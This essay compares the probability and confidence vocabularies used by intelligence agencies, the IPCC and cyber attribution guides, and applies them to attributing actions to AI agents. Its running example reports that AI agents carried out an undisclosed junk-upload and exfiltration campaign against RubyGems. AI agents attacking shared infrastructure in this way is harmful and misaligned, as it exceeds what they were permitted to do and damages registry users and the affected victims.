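# Graded confidence vocabularies for attributing actions to AI systems

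## What a graded attribution statement says

In May 2026, someone flooded RubyGems, the service that distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language, with junk uploads. Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, attributed a batch of them to an unnamed attacker with "confident, experienced Ruby authorship". In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gave a different account of the same episode: "We believe these were authored by internal OpenAI agents".

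An attribution is a judgment about who or what performed a given act. Investigators rarely have a complete record of the act, so they grade their attributions with words such as "likely", "high confidence" or "strong support". The exact statement they grade is the proposition, for instance "an AI agent uploaded these files". Intelligence analysts, climate scientists, forensic examiners and people who trace cyberattacks all use graded words, and in each field a word that seems clear to its writer can mean something else to the reader. For example, when Kitts and colleagues write "we believe", a reader can't tell from the phrase whether they would put the odds at 3 to 2 or 50 to 1.

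### Kent and the "serious possibility"

The best-known attempt to standardize the meaning of such words began with a misunderstanding. Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' joint judgments for the government. The key sentence of a March 1951 estimate was that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a committee of the agencies had approved the final text.

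A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the words to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board, who each gave somewhat different odds. The lowest were 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. They had agreed on the sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was more likely than not. That bothered Kent and his Board colleague Max Foster more than the chairman's misreading did. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and they had to wonder how much of the earlier agreement had been real.

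A survey that appeared alongside Kent's essay suggests that the Board's confusion was not unusual. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage each expression on a list conveyed. For "probably", 90% of the analysts came within ten points of the most common answer, which was 75. For "serious possibility", only 49% did, the answers had two peaks, and the significant range ran from 25 to 95. For "believe", the verb in the RubyGems report, the figure was 55%. Wark ran the survey informally and warned that office collusion or pressure from supervisors could have biased it, but either would more naturally produce false agreement than false disagreement.

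Kent blamed the adjective "serious". "Possible" covers everything between the impossible and the certain. In a ten-horse race, it is possible that any horse will win, however poor its chances. Adding "serious" suggests odds without committing the writer to any. Kent therefore ruled that "possible" must never take a modifier, and that analysts should keep it for important matters on which they cannot give odds.

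For everything else, Kent and Foster wanted a fixed table. They first attached a number to each of eleven phrases, but this made finer distinctions than the evidence could support. On their second try, they started from the numbers and kept only five steps.

| Kent's term | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
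| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Read strictly, the table has no word for a chance of 15%. This probably wouldn't have bothered Kent, who wanted only rough agreement. The bigger obstacle was opposition from colleagues whom Kent called "poets", in contrast to the "mathematicians" on Kent's own side. The poets held that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss the defined meanings however carefully the writer sticks to them. Kent admitted that this was true and deplored it. The CIA conceded in a later note to Kent's essay that the effort to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail". But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, did for a time print Kent's table inside the cover of its own estimates.

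### Three quantities behind the words

The Yugoslav estimate was a forecast, whereas an attribution concerns something that has already happened. The culprit either is or is not an AI agent, but it still makes sense to give odds. Kent's essay opens with an officer who describes an airfield in reconnaissance photographs as "almost certainly" military, because the only aircraft on it are military and the support area resembles those of known bases. The airfield already either is or is not military, so Kent's figure of 90 percent describes how strongly the evidence supports the officer's conclusion.

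That figure is the *probability of the proposition*, and a probability word expresses it: "An AI agent probably uploaded these packages."

A confidence rating describes how solid the basis for that probability is. Suppose two investigators both put the chance that an agent made the uploads at 70%. One has gone through the account records, the upload times and the code, and found mixed evidence. The other has heard a single rumour from a usually reliable friend. One new fact could move the second investigator's figure much further than the first's. The second investigator's confidence is therefore lower, and a report should give the reason for a low rating, as in this example: "Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on package names that anyone could have typed."

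*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Confidence depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because the result is hard to interpret, as in "we have moderate confidence that an agent probably did it". Kent had noticed a related problem in "we believe it likely that". If both halves express odds of 3 to 1, multiplying the probabilities gives a chance of about 56%, which no writer of that phrase intends. Kent ruled that "likely" expresses the odds and "we believe" adds only modesty.

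Kent's table had no column for confidence, although the bare "possible" partly filled that role by marking cases where the basis was too thin for any odds. In January 1976 the DIA tried a fuller version, in which analysts marked selected judgments with a percentage for probability and a letter from A to C for confidence in the source material (Marchio 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters, and in July the DIA kept the numbers and dropped the letters. Because only one reader in six replied, the survey is weak evidence about whether confidence ratings help people make decisions. It does suggest that readers will not welcome a second grade unless they can see its purpose.

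The remaining quantity is the *strength of one body of evidence*, as in "These package names are ten times more probable if an AI agent made the uploads than if a human did." Ten is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. An examiner who has seen only the packages can defend this sentence, but cannot say how probable it is that an agent made the uploads, because that depends on facts outside the packages.

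### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the piece of probability theory that connects the strength of evidence to the probability of a proposition. Write H for the proposition, R for its rival and E for the evidence. The rule gives the probability of H after seeing E as

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

and the same holds with R in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the awkward term, and leaves

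P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

or, in words,

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.**

The prior odds are the odds on H before considering the evidence in hand, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. If H and R are the only two possibilities, odds of *a* to *b* on H mean that H has probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 and one upload in five of this general sort comes from an agent. The prior odds are then 1 to 4 and the posterior odds are 10 to 4, which is a probability of 10/14, or 71%. On a registry where agents make one upload in a hundred, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same evidence gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or 9%. In Kent's vocabulary, attribution to an agent falls from "probable" to "almost certainly not", although the package names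 are the same.

Suppose a naming pattern appears in half of agents' uploads and one in twenty of humans'. If agents make one in five of 10,000 uploads, 1,000 of their 2,000 uploads have the pattern, as do 400 of the 8,000 human uploads, so an upload with the pattern comes from an agent 1,000 times out of 1,400. If agents make only one in a hundred, 50 agent uploads and 495 human uploads have the pattern, so an upload with it comes from an agent 50 times out of 545. The pattern is as good a clue in the second case as in the first, but human uploads that have it by accident now far outnumber the agent uploads that have it.

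A reader who takes "the evidence is ten times more probable if an agent did it" to mean "the odds are ten to one that an agent did it" has implicitly assumed even prior odds. This mistake is easy to make, especially when an investigator reports only the likelihood ratio.

Each further clue multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so another clue with a ratio of 10 would bring the 1-to-99 case to 100 to 99, about even. This is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that once one knows who made the uploads, seeing one clue does not make the other more or less likely. A package name and an author field that contain the same string probably fail this test, since whoever chose one chose the other, and counting both at full weight would exaggerate the case. The CIA studied Bayesian methods for its analysts in the 1970s, and Marchio quotes a former analyst, Jack Zlotnick, on the aim of using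 evidence fully "without making more of the evidence than it deserves".

The ratio also depends on which rival proposition is chosen. A sign that distinguishes machine-written code from human code may not distinguish one company's agents from another's, a limitation Kitts and colleagues acknowledged in the AI-text detector they ran on some of the packages. The phrase "strong evidence" is therefore incomplete unless the writer names both propositions.

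The rule also offers one way to interpret confidence ratings, though ODNI does not define them this way. Suppose the investigator can only place the likelihood ratio somewhere between 2 and 50. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the posterior probability is then between 33% and 93%. The investigator might still report 71% as a best guess, but should attach low confidence to it. Doubt about the prior odds widens the range in the same way. For acts by AI agents, the prior odds are often less certain than the likelihood ratio, because few people know how many agents are active in a given place.

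### Calibration

An analyst is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration can only be judged over many statements, so one miss at 90% doesn't show that an analyst is poorly calibrated, but forty misses in a hundred would be strong evidence. A well-calibrated analyst can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that agents make one upload in a hundred, and answers "1%" every time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which uploads came from agents. Checking calibration also requires words with agreed numbers, since nobody can score "serious possibility", and it requires finding out what actually happened. Forecasts usually resolve by a date, but many attributions never do, because the culprit stays silent and the logs stay private. The RubyGems case is an exception, because OpenAI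 confirmed that its agents had been involved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

### Which fields use which scale

US intelligence agencies use probability words and confidence ratings side by side, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. Many forensic laboratories, especially in Europe, grade only the evidence. Their phrases, such as "strong support", stand for ranges of the likelihood ratio, and they leave the prior odds to the court. Companies that trace cyberattacks mostly publish a confidence rating, often without a probability word. When one says with "high confidence" that a certain group broke into a network, the reader must guess whether this means the evidence is solid, the group is very probably guilty, or some blend of the two.

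## Words for probability

Kent's table never became a rule, but later versions of it did. Before the 2003 war, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Afterwards, intelligence organisations wrote policies for communicating probability, and virtually all of them chose standard words, according to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021). The first US version was a text box that the National Intelligence Council began printing in its estimates in 2005. It arranged the terms along a line from "remote" to "almost certainly", without percentages. ODNI added percentages in 2015 in *Analytic Standards*, which analysts usually call ICD 203.

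Britain had started earlier, when Defence Intelligence, which serves the Ministry of Defence, developed a "yardstick" in the early 2000s (Defence Intelligence, 2023). The current version appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British government analysts. NATO has a shorter list in a draft edition of its intelligence doctrine. The IPCC's list comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), and the panel kept it for its sixth report.

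| US (ICD 203) | UK (PHIA) | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | – | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
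| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | – | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

Terms in the same row often cover different probabilities, so each column has to be read on its own. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that such word lists vary greatly and that only a few have been tested empirically.

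### Touching, gapped and nested bands

ODNI's bands touch, so every chance from 1% to 99% has a word, but the word changes abruptly at each border. A judgment that moves from 79% to 81% changes from "likely" to "very likely", while one that moves from 56% to 79% stays "likely", although the odds have tripled, from about 1.3 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. Adjacent bands share their border values, so an analyst at exactly 80% may pick either word. The middle band is only ten points wide, which leaves analysts little room to avoid leaning either way.

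ODNI also offers two sets of synonyms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them. A report that mixes them must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. This is sensible, because a reader who finds "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next may well look for a difference in meaning.

NATO's probability bands also have no gaps between them, but there are only five, which makes them easier to remember and less informative. "Likely", for example, covers probabilities from 60% to 90%.

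PHIA leaves a gap of about five points between each band and the next. Defence Intelligence says a continuous scale would give "a false impression of accuracy". A border at 80% suggests that the analyst can tell 79% from 81%, which nobody can do with a handful of intercepted messages. But an analyst who thinks the chance is about 78% still has to choose a word, and different analysts may switch words at different points in the gap. PHIA tells analysts who use any other probability wording to state what it means.

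The British scale has a gap in the middle. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, so an analyst who finds two explanations equally probable has no term for that judgement. "Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. Unlike "serious possibility", it has a defined numerical range, but the range helps only readers who have the yardstick in front of them.

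The IPCC's probability bands are nested. "Virtually certain" lies within "very likely", which lies within "likely", so each term in the upper half sets only a minimum probability. A finding with a 95% chance of being true is "very likely" and, strictly, also "likely". This suits researchers who can show that a chance is at least two in three but can't say how much higher it is. However, readers can't tell whether "likely" means 68% or 98%. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to choose the most informative language, so a careful author who writes "likely" presumably means below 90%, though the table doesn't show that limit. They also describe the boundaries as "fuzzy" and allow some additional terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100% and "more likely than not" for anything above 50%.

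The scales also differ at their ends. The IPCC and NATO include 0 and 100% in their outermost bands, PHIA excludes only those two values, and ODNI stops at 1% and 99%. The last percentage point hardly matters for most forecasts, but it can matter for attributions, because the likelihood ratios of independent clues multiply. Starting from even odds, three independent clues with likelihood ratios of 10 each give odds of 1,000 to 1, or 99.9%. ODNI's nearest term for that is "almost certain", which also covers odds as low as 19 to 1.

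### One judgment on every scale

Suppose an investigator concludes that there is a 78% chance that an AI agent uploaded a set of packages.

| Scale | Word for 78% | Chances the word covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kent (1964) | Probable | 63–87% |
| US (ICD 203) | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| UK (PHIA) | None; "highly likely" is nearest | 80–90% |
| NATO | Likely | 60–90% |
| IPCC | Likely | 66–100% |

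On three of the four modern scales, a 78% chance is "likely", but the word covers a different range on each. On the US scale, 78% is near the top of the range, and a reader must allow for a chance as low as 55%. On the IPCC scale, 78% is in the lower half, and a reader must allow for near certainty. The British scale has no word for 78%. An investigator using it could round up two points to "highly likely" or down three to "likely", but neither range contains 78%.

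The scales differ more near the middle. Suppose the investigator puts 58% on an agent and 42% on a human, with no other candidates. A US analyst would call the agent the "likely" culprit and the human an "unlikely" one. A British analyst would agree about the agent but call the human a "realistic possibility". On the NATO scale both are an "even chance", and on the IPCC's both are "about as likely as not". The judgment is the same each time, but a lawyer for the person or organisation that set the agent running would much rather quote the British phrase about the human than the American one.

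Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. As a partial remedy, they suggest reporting both probabilities. An attribution could likewise give the probability that the agent took the action and the probability that the human did.

### The Pentagon's trial of printed percentages

Numbers avoid all these differences between tables, and the DIA tried printing them in its 1976 trial. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency during the trial, credited the idea to a predecessor, Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent. Graham and Kent had agreed that if a weatherman could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better as well. The stronger push came from Robert Ellsworth, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who had complained repeatedly about phrases like "it is believed."

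Analysts put the percentages into the text of selected short notices and appraisals, and into some longer estimates. Marchio reports that most readers who answered the DIA's survey said the figures increased their confidence in the information and in the agency's judgment, and made briefings based on the material more credible. They thought percentages were most useful in reports on current events and least useful in background reference material.

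Analysts were less happy. Several warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's "hunch" justified. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices, recalled that the figures "did not always work well". He blamed limited training in some cases, and the agency's failure to track how accurate its judgments turned out to be. That failure also weakens the favourable survey result, because readers trusted the reports more for having numbers when nobody had checked whether the DIA's analysts were well calibrated.

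After the trial, the agency extended the percentages to every major judgment in its notices. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably for another two years in some form. In 1978 some customers in the Defense Secretary's office still singled it out for praise. The DIA also arranged new courses in assessing and expressing uncertainty. A CIA analyst who took one found no support back at the office for using what it taught.

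Marchio has found no definitive explanation in the archives for why the practice ended. The most likely cause is that its sponsors left. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, and the White House committee that had pressed the agencies on uncertainty had closed in 1976. Eugene Tighe, the next director, had doubted as early as 1975 that expressing uncertainty explicitly "could be done or would be useful". Congressional investigations, budget cuts and a series of foreign crises also took up much of everyone's attention.

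Few people outside the Pentagon seem to have regretted losing the numbers. A CIA study of April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found them content with "probably" and "likely". None suggested copying the numerical experiments. The study acknowledged that these words did not mean the same to all readers. But people who misread such a word usually don't find out. The State Department chairman in Kent's story learned of his misreading only by asking. The interviewees' contentment is therefore poor evidence that the words work.

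### The case for numbers and the case against

One argument for numbers, besides clarity, is that they are easier to update with new evidence. Suppose a report says an agent "likely" made some uploads, and then a new clue turns up with a likelihood ratio of 10. On the US scale, "likely" means odds of anywhere from 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. Multiplying by 10 gives odds from 12 to 1 up to 40 to 1, or a probability between 92% and 98%, so the reader can't tell whether the attribution is now "very likely" or "almost certain". A reader who had been given 78% could calculate the new probability as 97%.

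Numbers also make it easier to check analysts' work. The US National Research Council argued in 2011 that without explicit figures, analysts can neither communicate their conclusions clearly nor evaluate their accuracy over time, and it urged the agencies to attach numerical probabilities whenever possible. Late in 2014, Marchio reported that ODNI was proposing to let analysts use numbers instead of words. The directive signed in January 2015 requires one of the two sets of terms and doesn't mention that alternative. The IPCC is more open to numbers. When its authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95%, without any of the terms in the table.

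The usual objection to numbers is false precision. PHIA uses words for this reason: most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look more exact than it is. But an analyst can give a range, such as "between 70 and 85%", and choose its width to suit the judgment, whereas an American analyst who writes "likely" always means 55 to 80%. A word with an official definition is therefore already a numerical claim, and its limits rest on no more data than a single figure would.

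I think that mostly disposes of the objection as a reason for preferring defined words, but it leaves a worry about readers.

The DIA's respondents trusted the reports more when they included percentages, and some of that trust may have come simply from seeing a number. A published record of how accurate past percentages were would let readers decide how much to trust new ones.

Analysts also resist numbers because numbers make them easier to hold to account. An analyst can defend "serious possibility" whatever happens, but not 78%. *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of the IPCC's graded language, describes such language as "protective" and as allowing "plausible hedging". The fear is reasonable, since a well-calibrated analyst will be wrong on 22 of every 100 judgments made at 78%, and a superior may remember only those. The analyst's best defence is that 78% implies 22 misses in 100, but this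 works only where somebody keeps the whole record, which the DIA did not do. Fear of being scored is a reason to use vague words, but not to use the official tables, whose bands can also be scored, though more coarsely.

Critics can also demand numbers as a tactic. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence, and at the 2021 session the Saudi Arabian delegation repeatedly asked for graded terms or quantities. It objected to the word "unequivocally", and in another dispute it argued that "more than 50%" corresponds to "likely", although the IPCC's own table matches it to "more likely than not". *Uncertainty* interprets these interventions as attempts to slow the meeting and cast doubt on statements that could not easily be quantified. The panel's defence was that some findings need no grade. Its guidance lets authors state findings as fact when the evidence is overwhelming,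 and a co-chair answered the objection to "unequivocally" by saying that the sentence was a statement of fact. A company whose agent is accused of an action could use the same tactic, asking for a figure and then attacking it.

### Odds on something that has already happened

Most of these scales grew out of forecasting, and some people deny that percentages make sense for past events. A well-known English example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013). A fire had damaged a council recycling centre, and the trial judge considered three possible causes, none of them inherently likely. Because the other two were much less likely, the judge concluded that an engineer's discarded cigarette end was "in law" the probable cause. The council's lawyer defended this reasoning by arguing that the legal test, the balance of probability, simply means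 a probability above 50%.

The Court of Appeal upheld the result but rejected the reasoning. It held that percentages can express the chance of a future event, but that nobody can properly say there is a 25% chance that something has happened, because "either it has or it has not."

*Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, a post on the Cambridge statisticians' website Understanding Uncertainty, replied that probability can express ignorance as well as chance, as it does in Kent's airfield example. A reader of the post gave the example of a die rolled out of sight. For anyone who hasn't looked, the chance of a six is one in six, and it rises to one in three when a reliable friend reports that the number is even, although the die hasn't moved. Another reader defended the court, arguing that the law treats a past event as certain once a judge has found it more likely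 than not. That is a fair account of what happens after the verdict, but the court's statement also rules out giving odds before it, while the judge is still weighing the evidence.

The court's reasoning about lists of suspects was sounder. It relied on *The Popi M*, a case about a ship that sank in calm seas. The owners blamed a collision with a submarine and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge ruled out the insurers' explanation and so accepted the submarine, despite thinking it extremely improbable. The House of Lords held that the owners had not proved their case. Elimination works only when the list of explanations is complete, so it is risky to attribute an act to an AI agent on the grounds that no known human group fits.

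Suppose an investigator considers only an agent and a human at a keyboard, and puts the probability that the agent was responsible at 78%. If there is a one-in-three chance that something else was responsible, such as an old script that nobody was watching, the agent's probability falls to two-thirds of 78%, or 52%. The US scale has a term for 52%, "roughly even chance", but the UK scale does not.

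The scales officially cover past events as well as future ones. PHIA applies its yardstick to whether an event "will occur, is occurring or has occurred", and the IPCC uses its terms for observed trends. The arithmetic is the same as for forecasts, but a figure near 50% means something different. A 50% forecast for a fair coin can't be improved, because the coin hasn't landed. For a past act, enough information would always move the figure to 0 or 100%, so 50% means that the evidence is missing or conflicting.

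An even chance is different from a lack of knowledge, and the IPCC does not let authors use "about as likely as not" for the latter. The rule is even more useful for attributions. An investigator with no evidence about a particular upload should use the prior probability, which is 1% on a registry where agents make one upload in a hundred. Calling it an even chance would overstate the probability that an agent was responsible by a factor of fifty. If the share of uploads that come from agents is also unknown, no probability word fits, and the investigator should say that they can't give odds.

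NATO notes that analysts rarely use the term "confirmed", because intelligence projects forward in time. But attributions can sometimes be confirmed, as when OpenAI acknowledged its agents' involvement in the RubyGems case. A report should then state the confirmed fact, and only that fact, without a probability word. The agents' involvement doesn't by itself establish who uploaded each package.

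## Ratings of confidence

An estimated probability of 78% can rest on complete server logs or on a single anonymous tip, and a confidence rating should make that difference clear. Under ODNI's directive, analysts may base their confidence on "the logic and evidentiary base" of a judgment and on how well they understand the topic. They should also explain what makes them uncertain, such as old information or gaps in their knowledge, and where appropriate name the developments that would change their minds.

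The directive bans putting a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. Many public attributions take the form "we assess with high confidence that an agent did it", which the ban does not cover because it contains no probability word.

### Levels without a definition

The directive never defines low, moderate and high. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, the US agencies' own college, examined the consequences in a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released. Congress had ordered the agencies in 2004 to express their uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive, in 2007, required analysts to state a confidence level and explain it. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts made,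 how hard the question was, and whether someone might be deceiving them. One agency could therefore assign "high" confidence where another, with the same evidence, assigned "moderate".

After senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, told analysts writing national estimates and the President's daily briefing in 2013 to state probability and confidence separately. Other offices could still decide whether to use confidence levels. Cardillo's rule entered the directive in 2015, but the arguments continued. The National Intelligence Council hired a contractor to work out what the levels represented, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. One analyst had suggested in an internal discussion that they were trying to express "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales."

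The university's researchers also noticed that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". A rating shared by most reports gives readers very little information about any one of them.

Part of the trouble is that the same facts determine both the probability and the confidence rating. Good sources make analysts more confident, and they also push the probability towards 0 or 100%. In the paper's example of two invented countries, an analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that confidence in this is moderate. The researchers consider it nonsense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade but that confidence in this is low.

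An investigator with poor information usually should not be almost certain, but there are exceptions. In a registry where AI agents make one upload in a hundred, an investigator who knows nothing about a particular upload can still be 99% sure that a human made it. The investigator has excellent information about the registry but none about the upload, and without a definition of confidence cannot tell whether to rate it low or high.

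The paper sets out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the levels on a sounder basis, replace them, or do nothing. It does not choose one, and readers were asked to vote. ODNI has since amended the directive, for instance to require annual training, but has not defined the levels.

### Two meanings of "high confidence"

Documents outside the directive do define the confidence levels. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) quotes the definitions in the National Intelligence Council's 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018) contains another set, and ODNI says the guide offers "a simple rubric" for attributing cyber operations when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The Congressional Research Service paraphrases the guide's levels in *Cybersecurity* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

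| Level | Iran estimate (2007) | Cyber guide (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Rests on high-quality information | Beyond a reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative |
| Moderate | Credibly sourced and plausible, but without the quality or corroboration for a higher rating | Clear and convincing evidence, but alternatives are possible |
| Low | Information too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences | Evidence points to one actor, but with significant gaps |

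The Iran definitions grade the quality of the information, so an analyst could have high confidence that the chance of something is 50%. The top two levels of the cyber guide use courtroom language. One of the phrases, "beyond a reasonable doubt", is a standard for how probable guilt must be, and a 50% chance could not meet it, however good the sources. Only the guide's lowest level refers to gaps in the information.

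Private companies have to pick one of these meanings or invent their own. The security company Sophos adapted the version that grades information. For high confidence, it requires consistent, high-quality reports from several sources and a low risk of deception, and it warns that a high-confidence judgment might still be wrong. When Sophos attributes a break-in with "high confidence", it is describing its sources, whereas a firm that follows the cyber guide uses the same phrase to rule out other suspects.

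Agencies don't always follow their own definitions either. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that the main findings of the Iran estimate use the word "confidence" 19 times to express how likely something is, although its opening pages explain that confidence and probability differ. No prediction in the estimate comes with both a probability and a confidence level. They also found that the estimate tended to use confidence for past events, such as Iran's halt to its weapons programme in 2003, and words like "probably" for the future. This may explain why attributions so often come with a confidence level alone. "Probably" sounds odd about something that either happened or didn't, as it did to the judges in the *Nulty* case, and "high confidence" seems to avoid the problem.

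### The IPCC's procedure

The 2010 note by Mastrandrea and colleagues gives climate scientists a written procedure for choosing a confidence level, which the American directive lacks. They first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high, and finally combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but the note gives no fixed table for combining them, so "robust evidence, low agreement" could lead to different confidence levels.

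Whether authors may then add a likelihood depends on what they know. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, reproduce the note's rules, which come down to this:

| What authors know about a quantity | What they report |
|---|---|
| Little: it is ambiguous, or they understand its causes poorly | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction of change or its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
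| A range of values | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability or a full distribution | The probability or distribution, for which confidence should be high or very high |

In the last case, authors need not state the confidence level. "Very likely" on its own therefore implies that the authors also have high confidence, but only readers who know the rule will notice. IPCC authors with poor evidence are meant to leave out the likelihood. Intelligence analysts often can't do that, because a minister facing a deadline wants odds even when the evidence is poor.

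The agreement rating also needs care outside climate science. Research teams that independently reach the same result provide support for it, but five security companies that name the same culprit may all have read the same report, in which case their agreement adds almost no support.

Authors apply the procedure unevenly. Janzwood (2020) counted the graded terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. Confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the graded terms in their respective summaries for policymakers. Likelihoods and the separate ratings of evidence and agreement were almost absent from the summaries, although the evidence and agreement ratings remained common in the chapters. Low ratings were also rarer in the summaries than in the chapters. The summaries therefore make the science look more settled than the chapters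 do, mainly because authors choose their firmest findings for the summaries.

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people, most of whom had helped write the land and ocean reports. Most treated the step from evidence and agreement to confidence as a routine conversion, but two thought that stating a confidence level meant taking personal responsibility for the finding. Some teams wrote their text first and added the graded terms near the end. Most interviewees thought that likelihood expresses the result of a model or statistical analysis, while confidence is the authors' own judgment of the finding, but one thought that "very confident" and "very likely" express practically the same degree of trust. Only two had worked on the IPCC's physical science volumes, whose authors use likelihoods most, so the sample may understate how well some teams understand the scales.

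The disagreement affects the likelihood an author reports. Suppose a climate model gives a result a 90% chance. An author thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is sound, and that the result has a 50% chance if it isn't. The author's overall probability is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. With these same beliefs, an author who uses likelihoods to report model results would write "very likely, medium confidence", and one who uses them for an overall verdict would write "likely". A reader who sees "likely, medium confidence" and doesn't know that the author has already allowed for the model's flaws may discount the 78% again and end up at about 70%.

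Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors in 2018, early in the panel's sixth round of reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so that gap is uncertain. When the researchers showed respondents pairs of ratings, one for evidence and one for agreement, their confidence rose more with evidence than with agreement. Between 12% and 14% refused to give a confidence level when evidence was robust but agreement low, when agreement was high but evidence low, or when both were low. Only 3% refused when both were at their highest.

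The survey also asked what range of probabilities each combination of terms meant. Half of the ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the IPCC's official band of 66–100%. With medium confidence, only 18% did. Those ranges were wider, and both ends moved towards 50%, as they would if people were lowering the likelihood because of doubts about its basis. The note never tells report writers to do this, so they were not treating likelihood and confidence as separate grades, although the note lists them separately.

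There are proposals to reform the 2010 note for the IPCC's seventh assessment, but no sign yet of a replacement. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that confidence levels under the present framework often rest on experts' judgment, with no process that others could repeat. It proposes basing them on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the relevant studies by a fixed method, at least for research on whether climate policies worked. Background material that the IPCC (2026) prepared for its methods workshops covers systematic reviews, studies of past policies and artificial intelligence. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the physical science report to expert reviewers from August to October, so any change to the scales would now reach its authors in the middle of their work.

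### Layers of a cyber attribution

A cyber attribution usually combines several findings, whereas climate authors grade one finding at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service, US investigators study the attackers' techniques, the malicious software and the features of the attack, then trace the servers that controlled it. They combine this evidence with what they know about who might want to attack the victim, and with reports from companies, think tanks and the press. They check their hypotheses against several sources and consider rival culprits before giving an assessment and a confidence level.

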